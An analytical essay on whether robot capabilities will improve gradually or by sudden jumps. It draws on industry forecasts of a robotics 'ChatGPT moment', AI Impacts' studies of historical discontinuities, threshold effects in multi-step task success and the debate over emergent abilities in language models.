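# Do robot capabilities improve gradually or by sudden jumps? The evidence from robotics and the history of technology

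## The dispute, and what a robot has to do

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, works out a response and moves. Most of the robots that automated manufacturing stand in one place and repeat one task, as The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* notes. A general-purpose robot would do many kinds of physical work, such as unloading a van, restocking a shelf or clearing a kitchen table, in places its makers had never seen. No company has yet shown a robot that does this reliably. Some of the people who build and finance robots expect a single advance to produce one within a few years, while others expect it to take a long series of small improvements.

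Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the view that a breakthrough is imminent. He runs Nvidia, whose chips train and run many of the largest AI systems. Nvidia also sells chips and software to robot makers, so he has an interest in the answer. In January 2025, at the CES electronics trade show in Las Vegas, he said that "the ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the corner" (NVIDIA, 2025). A year later, he said in his keynote that the moment was "nearly here" (Fortune, 2026), but Nvidia's press release the same day quoted him as saying that it "is here" (NVIDIA, 2026). By October 2026, according to Geo News' *Jensen Huang says Physical AI is next big thing* (2026), he was describing robots as already going through their ChatGPT phase, while conceding that technical, safety and cost limits still hindered easy adoption.

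Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, and Hans Peter Brondmo, who led Alphabet's Everyday Robots project, took the other side in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in May 2026, arguing that no single breakthrough will make robots generally useful. Understanding AI (2026) draws a similar conclusion from interviews with many roboticists and lists what is still missing. Robots handle objects poorly, cope badly with new situations and rarely manage tasks longer than a few minutes. They also have to run for hours without breaking down, cost little to build and repair, and be safe next to people. Understanding AI predicts that all this will take many years, perhaps decades.

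Much of the disagreement is about how many separate things robots still lack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose investment fund holds a stake in the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence, thinks they lack essentially one. As 聯合新聞網's *大舉押注機器人 AI股神：將迎來下個「 ChatGPT時刻」* summarises his view, today's hardware can already do most physical work and lacks only the intelligence to do it unaided. If he is right, a better AI model could make robots capable of all that work at once. Teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person, provides some evidence for this. Understanding AI points out that human operators were apparently controlling Tesla's Optimus humanoids when they served drinks at a party in October 2024, so the hardware was capable of bartending but the software was not.

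But that evidence covers only one evening of pouring drinks. It doesn't show whether the same machine could work a shift every day for three years at a price an employer would pay. Fortune raises the same doubt about Huang's claim, because combining hardware, software, sensors and safety systems into a product remains slow and expensive however good the AI becomes.

### Ability, cost and use

Three things could change suddenly: what the best robot can do, what a robot costs, and how many robots are in use. They need not change together, and people who talk about a "ChatGPT moment" often mean different ones.

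Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, has given the most exact definition of a "ChatGPT moment" for robots, based on ability. In August 2026 he put the threshold at robots that complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, with only spoken or written instructions, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026). This is less demanding than it sounds, because a robot could meet it with an overall success rate of 64% if it failed one task in five in the settings it handles well and every task in the rest. Wang He of Galbot, a Beijing robotics company, sets a similar bar of 70 to 80% success on tasks the robot was not specifically trained for. China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), which reports his view, defines the phrase instead as the point at which a technology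 leaves niche circles and ordinary people feel its practical value. Public attention of that sort can surge after one good television performance, even if robots can do no more for customers than before.

Others mean a moment when robots come into wide use. In *When robots meet commercial reality*, the columnist O'Connor (2026) finds ChatGPT striking because it reached 100 million monthly users within two months. If Huang means adoption at that speed, she thinks the wait will be much longer. Abhinav Gupta, a co-founder of the robotics company Skild AI, also means deployment but reaches the opposite conclusion. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports his view that the moment is real and will arrive one deployment at a time. Such an arrival is hard to distinguish from gradual progress.

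Even a single speaker can use the phrase in different senses. In a June 2025 interview published in SHINE's *Unitree Robotics shares vision for China's robot revolution* (2025), Wang Xingxing used it for the time when humanoids "will truly enter workplaces and homes", which is about use. The 80% definition of August 2026 is about ability. By October he was talking of a tipping point for large-scale commercial adoption, according to Feng's *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption*. Comparing his forecasts can show whether he has grown more optimistic only if they are forecasts of the same thing.

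The release of ChatGPT is also an ambiguous example of a jump. Fortune notes that the models behind it had existed for several years before its release in late 2022, and that the user experience made much of the difference. On that reading, use jumped suddenly, but the underlying ability had grown more steadily out of public view.

Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 to 166,400 yuan. Part of the fall in the average may reflect a shift towards smaller models. The cost of a robot's work is separate from its purchase price. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports Aschenbrenner's estimate that a robot can already do an hour of physical labour for $22 and that mass adoption could bring this down to $1. Unless his figure already allows for speed, a robot that takes four times as long as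 a person would cost $88 for the work that person does in an hour.

The number of robots in use can also grow faster than the useful work they do. China's industry ministry counted about 20,000 humanoids built in the country in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, China Daily reports. But over 85% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026). That left less than 15% for all other uses, including factory work.

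This matters to anyone who has to plan. A company deciding whether to design a warehouse around human pickers, or a government deciding how many people to train for such jobs, can watch a gradual trend and adjust, but a jump leaves them little time. If ability jumped while robots were still scarce, planners would have some years of warning while manufacturers built the machines and customers installed them. If many robots with capable hardware were already in use, new software could reach them by download, without that delay. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty* reports that The Economist advises preparing for robots now because the speed of AI progress has already surprised people.

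### Inside the machine

Infobae's *Qué es el momento ChatGPT para los robots* (2026) lists the parts of Unitree's H2 Plus, a recent humanoid, and the maker's figures for them. The robot has a stereo camera in its head, more cameras at its wrists, an inertial sensor that tracks how its body tilts and accelerates, and touch sensors in its fingers. Motors drive 75 degrees of freedom, the independent ways its body and hands can bend or turn. Each arm can carry seven kilograms in normal operation. An onboard computer does the processing, and the battery lasts about three hours.

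A robot's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The computer reads the cameras and joint positions, the policy produces a small movement command, and the motors carry it out. This loop typically repeats many times a second. Most of the current argument is about policies, which engineers can create in a few quite different ways.

The oldest method is to write the rule by hand. An engineer specifies where the arm should go and when the gripper should close. The result is a policy only in the broad sense, because the robot has learned nothing. This works very well when the part is always in the same spot, but fails when somebody moves it. Feng reports Wang Xingxing as saying that many robot models still depend on developers' manual programming, training and feedback.

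In *imitation learning*, a person does the task by operating the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the operator's commands. A training program then adjusts a neural network until it produces similar movements from similar images. Physical Intelligence used this method to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, which took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI. Across the household tasks in the same project, the robot succeeded 52% of the time, and on almost all of them it took four to ten times as long as a person. A known weakness of the method is that small errors add up. If the robot grips the sock slightly out of place, the cameras show a view that no example covered, which makes the next movement worse.

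*Reinforcement learning* replaces the human example with trial and error. A programmer defines a reward, a score that rises when, say, the robot moves forward and drops when it falls over. The policy begins with nearly random movements, and an algorithm shifts it towards whatever raised the score. On a real machine this would take far too long and break too many parts, so engineers usually do it in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once and falls do no damage. They then copy the policy to the physical robot and hope that the simulated physics was close enough. SHINE reports that Unitree's robots learned their aerial cartwheels and other martial-arts moves through reinforcement learning and captured data. Engineers can also mix the two approaches. NVIDIA, for example, offers tools that generate many synthetic motions in simulation for imitation learning.

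A *vision-language-action model* is a newer kind of policy, a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, a model for humanoids, is one example. Developers usually start from a model already trained on a great many images and texts, then train it further on robot data. The model therefore has some knowledge of what a mug is and what "put it in the sink" means before it is trained on any robot data. One network can also handle many tasks, whereas older methods needed a new policy for each. But the images and texts contain hardly any information about how hard to squeeze the mug. That has to come from robot data, and nobody has a collection of it comparable to the text on the internet.

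### Backflips and drinks cans

Robotics engineers divide physical skill into *locomotion*, which is moving the robot's own body by walking, running or climbing stairs, and *manipulation*, which is grasping, moving and changing objects. Locomotion often looks harder to an onlooker. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are poor judges of what is impressive in robotics. He said robots can do acrobatics that few humans could manage, but lifting a Coke can "turns out to be very, very difficult".

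The reason lies partly in what the robot touches. A dancing robot mostly has to predict its own body, because, as Brian Machado of the robotics company Bracket Bot told the same publication, "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to a hand, and a simulator that models the floor accurately may still get the crisps wrong. Reinforcement learning in simulation, which makes practice plentiful, therefore suits locomotion much better than manipulation. Manipulation also tolerates less error. Wang Xingxing describes a robot hand that comes very close to the object but cannot correct the last small error by touch, so the success rate collapses. He calls this the biggest bottleneck in the field. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, says that solving manipulation would unlock more than 90% of the value in robotics.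 He has a commercial interest in that claim, but most paid physical work does consist of handling things.

The other hard requirement is *generalisation*, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that were absent from the training data. Other abilities are easily mistaken for it. China Daily reports that at a Shanghai exhibition in July 2026, spectators kept moving the bread, kettle and cups while a Galbot robot made breakfast, and the robot found them each time and finished. The Understanding AI article describes a Galbot robot seen two months earlier in a pharmaceutical warehouse, where it took about 40 seconds to move each box from shelf to chute. Galbot had to retrain that robot for every new product in stock. Coping with familiar objects in new positions is a real achievement, but a warehouse that adds products every week needs a robot that can handle boxes it wasn't trained on.

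In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, which people do without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. The Economist gives a current version of Moravec's paradox, in which language models may have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, while robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. The paradox is a reason to doubt that progress in language models will carry over to robots by itself, but it describes only what has been difficult so far and may not always hold.

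It also helps explain why demonstrations mislead. When a person does one difficult thing well, others can usually guess what else that person can do. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-robot maker iRobot, argues that this kind of guess fails completely for AI programs, whose competence may be extraordinarily narrow. He was writing about language models, but people make the same inference about robots when they see a backflip on television and conclude that the robot could load a dishwasher, although the policy that controls the backflip may never have been used to handle dishes.

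## What counts as a sudden jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has searched the history of technology for sudden progress. Its researchers call a sudden advance a discontinuity, or jump, and measure its size by how many years earlier it came than the previous trend implied.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. The researchers choose a *metric*, the quantity whose progress they want to track, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day. They collect the best figure they can find for each date and work out how fast the metric has been improving, usually as an average between an earlier record and the latest one. When a new record arrives, they divide the improvement by that past rate, which gives the number of years the old trend would have needed. Then they subtract the years that actually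 passed:

$$\text{size of jump in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

In their example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The metric has gained 200 units in five years, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps delayed progress from counting as a jump. If a metric stays flat for a century and then rises all at once to its earlier trend, the formula gives zero.

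The size of a jump depends heavily on how slowly the field was progressing before it. If the same metric had been rising by 20 units a year, the step to 800 would equal ten years of progress and would have come only five years early. So robots that were already improving quickly would need a bigger advance to count as a jump than robots that had barely improved for decades.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is ten to a hundred years ahead of the past trend, and large if it is a hundred years or more ahead. It calls a jump *robust* if the past trend was clear enough for the new point to plainly depart from it, which a researcher judges by eye. This label is needed for data like those on historical book production, which are noisy and have gaps of fifty or a hundred years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) says it is therefore unsurprising that a point sometimes lands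 a century ahead of the best-guess curve.

### How the choices change the verdict

AI Impacts normally assumes that a trend is linear, adding the same amount each year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage each year. The choice changes the size of the jump in the example above. Two units a year on a base of 600 is growth of a third of a percent. If the trend kept growing by that percentage, the step to 800 would take about 86 years, so the jump would be 81 years instead of the 95 given by a linear trend.

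With real data the difference can be much larger. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built in the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. The *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early against an exponential trend. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens so fast that it reaches infinity on a particular date, here in the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 to 13 years early against that curve. The hyperbola fits the earlier ships better, but it was a terrible forecast. Grace's impression is that about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at the ship's length and got a jump of about 40 years.

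Whether a change counts as a sudden jump also depends on how broad the metric is. The first working transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, advanced the speed of sending a 140-character message by about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosive power cheaper. A robot hand might suddenly get much faster at picking up one kind of box while the cost of running the warehouse barely changes.

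A record can also be a poor guide to typical products. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, so a shipping company planning its fleet had little reason to care that the record had jumped. A robot's single performance on a stage is the same kind of record, but a customer needs to know what the robot they receive can do.

### Fast growth and changes of slope

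Progress can be rapid without a jump. A metric that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, but none of that growth is a jump if the metric had already been doubling every year before that. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes this distinction for AI and tries to explain how a discontinuous rise would differ in practice from one that is only very fast.

A *change of slope* is a lasting rise in the rate of progress without one outsized step. For example, around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. But the new records came so close together that none was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. If the recent stretches are treated as separate trends, there are four jumps, each equal to 12 to 25 years of progress.

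A jump can also coincide with a change in the rate of progress. In 1987, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance. AI Impacts measures the jump as equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate, and the rate also rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace thinks the change in rate is more basic than the jump in cases like this.

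It takes time to tell these patterns apart. AI Impacts generally recognises a new, faster trend only at its third point, since one surprising record might be a fluke. Similarly, somebody who saw a startling robot next year would need to see the next few records before knowing whether the field had jumped once or started to improve faster.

### Threshold effects

Ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest regular liner. AI Impacts counts this as a large jump, although planes had been getting faster for years. Their speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, so years of gradual improvement showed up in the record on a single day.

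A *threshold effect* is a smooth gain in an underlying quantity that appears sudden in a measure counting only full success. Long robot tasks are especially prone to it. Suppose clearing a table takes 20 steps, all of which have to go right. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^{20}$. Raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% then raises the success rate of the whole task from 12% to 82%.

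Now suppose that the error rate per step starts at 40% and halves every three years, which is as steady as progress gets.

| Year | Each step succeeds | Steps done correctly, out of 20 | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 12 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 6 | 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 9 | 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 12 | 97.5% | 19.5 | 60% |
| 15 | 98.75% | 19.75 | 78% |

Counting correct steps would show large gains early and small ones later, while counting cleared tables would show almost no progress for three years and then a rapid rise. If the earlier trend was linear, the rise in the success rate from 1% to 12% took three years instead of the expected 29, a moderate jump of 26 years. If the trend was exponential, the rise isn't a jump, because the success rate had grown about 300-fold in the previous three years and then grew only tenfold. Neither conclusion is robust, because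 both trends are based on only two earlier points.

The same improvement looks different again when measured by the length of task a machine can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues make the same assumptions and calculate how many steps a language model can chain together before its success rate falls to a chosen level $s$. The answer is $\ln s / \ln p$, where $p$ is the success rate per step. For a success rate of one half, that is about 7 steps at 90% per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Small gains near 100% therefore keep multiplying the length of feasible tasks, even though they look like diminishing returns. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that if the error per step falls exponentially over time, the feasible length rises exponentially. Task length would then show steady growth, with no takeoff.

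All of this assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which is often wrong. Suppose a robot does every step perfectly in good light and fails every step in bad light, and the light is good on 90% of its attempts. Its average success per step is 90%, but it also clears the table 90% of the time, instead of the 12% expected if the steps were independent. Toby Ord applies similar arithmetic to AI software agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He uses a constant failure rate partly as a baseline for measuring departures from it, and doesn't claim that the agents' failure rate is exactly constant.

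The formula also assumes that a single error ruins the task. A robot that notices it has dropped a fork and picks it up can do much better. If it gets 90% of steps right at the first attempt and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 95% and it finishes the table 36% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it finishes 82% of the time, as often as the robot that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nothing. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in errors, but only if the errors are repairable, and dropping a glass usually isn't.

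Recovery is harder when one error leads to another, as can happen with imitation learning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software agents. After an agent's call to a software tool departed from the standard sequence, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate too. In the paper's simple model, which uses illustrative numbers, whether an agent survives a long run depends mainly on how often it detects and repairs its errors.

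### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers on language models have already argued at length about whether sudden gains are real or come from the scoring. The argument began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Wei and colleagues plotted test scores against the amount of computation used in training. On problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Wei and colleagues listed dozens of such jumps and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models.

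They themselves recognized that a test demanding an exactly correct answer can hide gradual gains. On six of the tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this didn't fully explain the sudden jumps, because they also saw them in classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps to get wrong.

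Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the scoring explanation much further. They found that, of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, more than 92% appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly. The other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, so a rise from 10% to 30% adds no points if a wrong option has 40%. This second method is their answer to the point about classification.

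They then changed only the scoring of GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems. They counted roughly how many digits were wrong instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, and the sudden rise became a smooth improvement. They also generated more test problems, because a test of 100 questions can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that never does. With enough questions, even the small models scored above chance. For Google's LaMDA models, they replaced the second score with one that uses the probability of the correct option, and the jumps they examined also disappeared. They were able to produce "emergent" abilities in image networks by scoring them strictly. Their mathematical model assumes that errors in different digits are independent, which they admit isn't true, but its predictions roughly matched the results.

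This was strong evidence that many of the published jumps were threshold effects, but later work found some that remained when the scoring changed. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of their size. On some tasks, performance began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous scores. They caution that losses from models trained on different text aren't directly comparable, and that larger models won't necessarily bring new tipping points.

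Prediction has also remained difficult. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that only a minority of the formulas relating training to performance on particular tasks extrapolate reliably. The paper's own method checks how well a model predicts each word of an expert's solution, which can reveal progress on problems the model still fails. This roughly halved the error of forecasts that extrapolated across an 18-fold increase in computation. Researchers can therefore sometimes measure hidden progress, but they have to find the right measure for each kind of task.

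These curves also plot progress against computation, whereas jumps in the history of technology are measured against time. Progress that is smooth in computation can be sudden in time if a developer builds a much larger model all at once. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest earlier model, which Microsoft had introduced months before. Commenters on Sempere's post *A prior for technological discontinuities* debated whether this made GPT-3 a jump. One thought it an almost central example of continuous progress, since OpenAI had followed a known *scaling law*, a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. On this view, any break would have come from spending, which outsiders can track separately. Another replied that a model could be on trend in predicting text and still be a jump in writing code, although he agreed that GPT-3 probably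 wasn't a jump.

### When only the whole task counts

A threshold effect can matter in practice even if it appears only under all-or-nothing scoring. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and a restaurant can't use a robot that does 18 of the 20 steps and leaves a wine glass on the floor. The restaurant needs the whole task done, so a rise in the all-or-nothing score from 12% to 82% turns the robot from a nuisance into something perhaps worth paying for. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the language-model dispute and describes a similar view, that even a smooth curve can contain a practically significant jump when performance passes a baseline.

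The threshold is sharper in some jobs than in others. A robot that unloads 90% of the boxes from a van has done 90% of the work, and a person can move the rest. Human help also makes the threshold less sharp in jobs where every step has to succeed. If a robot tries to clear 20 tables a day and an employee steps in whenever it fails, the employee will step in about four times a day at an 82% success rate and about 18 times at 12%. A business might start using the robot at a success rate between those two, depending on wages and how much damage each failure does.

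Smooth measures, such as how often each step fails and how often the robot repairs its own mistakes, are still useful because they could show a customer in advance that a robot is getting close to clearing a table. A customer who checks only whether the robot can clear the table will see years of failure and then, quite quickly, success. Wang Xingxing's 80% definition of a ChatGPT moment is also a pass-or-fail threshold, so robots could cross it on a particular day without any sudden advance in their abilities.

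### Whether hindsight makes everything look smooth

A commenter on Sempere's post objected to the whole exercise, arguing that a researcher with enough archives, hindsight and variables to choose from can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. Coronavirus cases also followed a smooth line, but that did little to help the people the pandemic took by surprise. Large ships may have improved gradually in Europe, but he doubted that the change seemed gradual to the Aztecs. He thought it better to ask whether the effects were sudden for large groups of people and the way they made decisions.

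Sempere replied that he had taken 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged for himself which had jumped, without smoothing anything over. Engineers went through several versions of radar during the Second World War, but he counted it as a big jump because progress was so fast and because it disrupted German decisions by making their submarines much less effective. He added that if he had explained some jumps away, his count would be too low and would still give a minimum. He accepted that some of the criticism could apply to AI Impacts, which hadn't classed printing as a large and robust jump.

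I think the objection is right about consequences but doesn't make the trend useless.

Surprise depends on who was watching, so if it were the only test, every technology would count as a sudden jump for somebody. The Aztecs met European ships after centuries of gradual shipbuilding that they had no way to observe. A company or government that follows robotics, however, can see the trend and act on it.

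A real jump can be predictable. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, which cut a weapon's travel time between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. Grace points out that a ballistic missile has to fly at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the time. Anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than plane speeds could have forecast that the speed record would jump once rockets could fly that far.

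The objection applies more strongly to the choice of metric. AI Impacts estimates each trend from the records before the new one, which limits hindsight in fitting the curve, but its researchers chose what to measure long after the events. Forecasters can avoid this problem with robots by choosing metrics now, such as the share of whole tasks a robot completes in kitchens it has never seen, and publishing the results every year, even when the figure is close to zero.

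## How often technologies have jumped, and why

In April 2020, AI Impacts published the main results of its study of 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of the tallest buildings to deaths from syphilis. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress. These came from 63 events, since one event can cause jumps in several trends. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump.

Many of these jumps are hard to tell from noise. The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust, and 14 to be both robust and large, meaning at least a hundred years ahead of a clear trend. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). The table lists the ten events, then three cases in which AI Impacts looked for a jump of ten years or more and found none.

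| Development | Metric | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 years |
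| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Weight of the largest ship | about 400 years |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 years |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |
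| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 years |
| Optical fibre | Data rate multiplied by distance | none |
| Particle accelerators | Energy of the particles | none |
| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | none |

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses the George Washington Bridge as an example. From 1826 to 1929, the record span of a suspension bridge grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. The new bridge then beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken about 130 years at the old rate. Grace isn't sure why it was so long, but she notes that its designers used a new theory that let them leave out the usual stiffening trusses. It also crossed an unusually valuable stretch of water, between New York City and New Jersey.

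A new technology's chance of a large jump is probably below 32%, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They gathered candidates from their own knowledge and from searches, offered the public a bounty for suggestions, and then studied the promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) covers around fifty further suggestions that they never fully investigated. They therefore call their rate a loose upper bound for similar trends. The bound isn't strict, because they followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

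The 32% also includes jumps at any time in the period studied, which for tall structures is thousands of years. On average, a trend had one large robust jump per thousand years. At least 37 of the 88 jumps come from just six trends, four of which measure tall structures in slightly different ways and two of which measure the size of British warships.

On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in trends that had at least one. So even in a sample chosen for its sudden advances, most progress came in other ways. Jumps haven't obviously become more frequent in modern times. Grace counts nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps, and seven of them happened by 1960.

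### Records and purposes

AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by how closely each one measures the purpose of the activity. A *feature* is a good quality that isn't the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A *performance proxy* roughly captures the purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day. AI Impacts found at least one jump in 13 of the 16 trends in product features (81%). It found jumps in two of the six product performance proxies (33%), and neither was large.

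With so few trends, some of this gap may be luck. If both kinds were equally likely to jump, a gap this wide in the same direction would still appear about one time in twenty. Overlap between the trends weakens the evidence further.

There is good reason to expect a gap, though, because an engineer can push one quality very far by giving up the others. The Paris Gun, which the German army used in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells 25 miles into the air. But the shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

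Many robot records are features in this sense, such as sprint speed, the weight an arm can lift and the number of joints in a hand. A laboratory can break one with a robot that overheats after a minute or costs far more than any customer would pay. Such records will probably jump now and then, but a jump is weak evidence that robots have become more useful. A warehouse manager would learn more from the number of boxes a robot moves in a shift, after accounting for the time staff spend helping it.

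However, the 33% may be too low for the share of tables a robot clears. A threshold effect can make that share rise suddenly, even though it measures something close to what the customer wants.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking his 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that other people had made for other reasons. The list includes aviation, radar, roller coasters, condoms and perpetual motion machines. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, before judging whether it had jumped. He concluded that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the actual or possible jumps as big, which is 24% of the list.

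He defined "big" more loosely than AI Impacts defined "large and robust", since he didn't fit any trends. He guessed that about a third of his 12 technologies would pass the stricter test. That gives four in 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to about 10%. He thought the stricter test excluded some real jumps for lack of good data, such as the fall in book prices after printing arrived in Europe.

Korzekwa checked the guess of a third against the technologies that both projects had covered. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the seven (43%), all of them large and robust. The guess may therefore be a little low, though seven cases are too few to settle it.

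Korzekwa also thought that the list mixed broad categories, such as robotics, with narrow ones, such as condoms. A broad category contains many technologies, any of which might jump, so the rate for a single technology should be lower than the rate for a category. Sempere went back to his data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones. Medium jumps were more common in the broad categories, at 29% against 10%. He suggested that a broad field may have more opportunities for jumps, while each jump moves the whole field less.

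Robotics includes motors, batteries, grippers, walking and driving, and a jump in one of these is much more likely than a jump in the ability to do general housework.

Sempere also estimated how long big jumps take to arrive. He counted the years from the start of each technology to its first big jump, using 1750 as the start for anything older. The average wait was 88 years, excluding printing, which jumped before 1750. That is roughly a 1% chance per year, but only for technologies that jump at some point. Multiplying it by the 10% chance that a technology ever makes a large robust jump gives about 0.1% a year for a technology about which nothing else is known.

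The estimated yearly chance of a big jump depends heavily on starting the count in 1750. *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (Sempere, 2020) dates the start of aviation to 630 BC and its first big jump to 1902, with the Wright brothers. The wait was therefore 2,532 years, or 152 if the count starts in 1750. When Sempere counted from each technology's first mention, the average wait was 1,055 years and the yearly chance fell to 0.1%, even for technologies that eventually jump. He preferred the later start because, apart from printing, his earliest big jump was in about 1850.

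In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) answered "Maybe" on whether robotics had plausibly jumped, and rated the possible jump as small. He remarked that robotics had progressed more since the 18th century than in all earlier history, but that robots still weren't "pretty good" in an absolute sense. He also answered "Maybe" for automation, a separate entry, and rated that possible jump as medium. He thought automation might have jumped with the controllers of the 1900s or the switch to digital control in the 1960s, and he singled out the Kiva warehouse robots that Amazon uses as much better than their competitors.

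These are one person's quick impressions from 2020, and he admitted that he didn't know the field of automation. They are weak evidence, but they suggest that someone looking through the history of robots for big jumps didn't find an obvious one.

### New physics

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. The earlier progress was two doublings in a thousand years, and nuclear weapons added about eleven more at once. Based on these round numbers, that jump equals about 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate, broadly similar to AI Impacts' estimate of 7,000.

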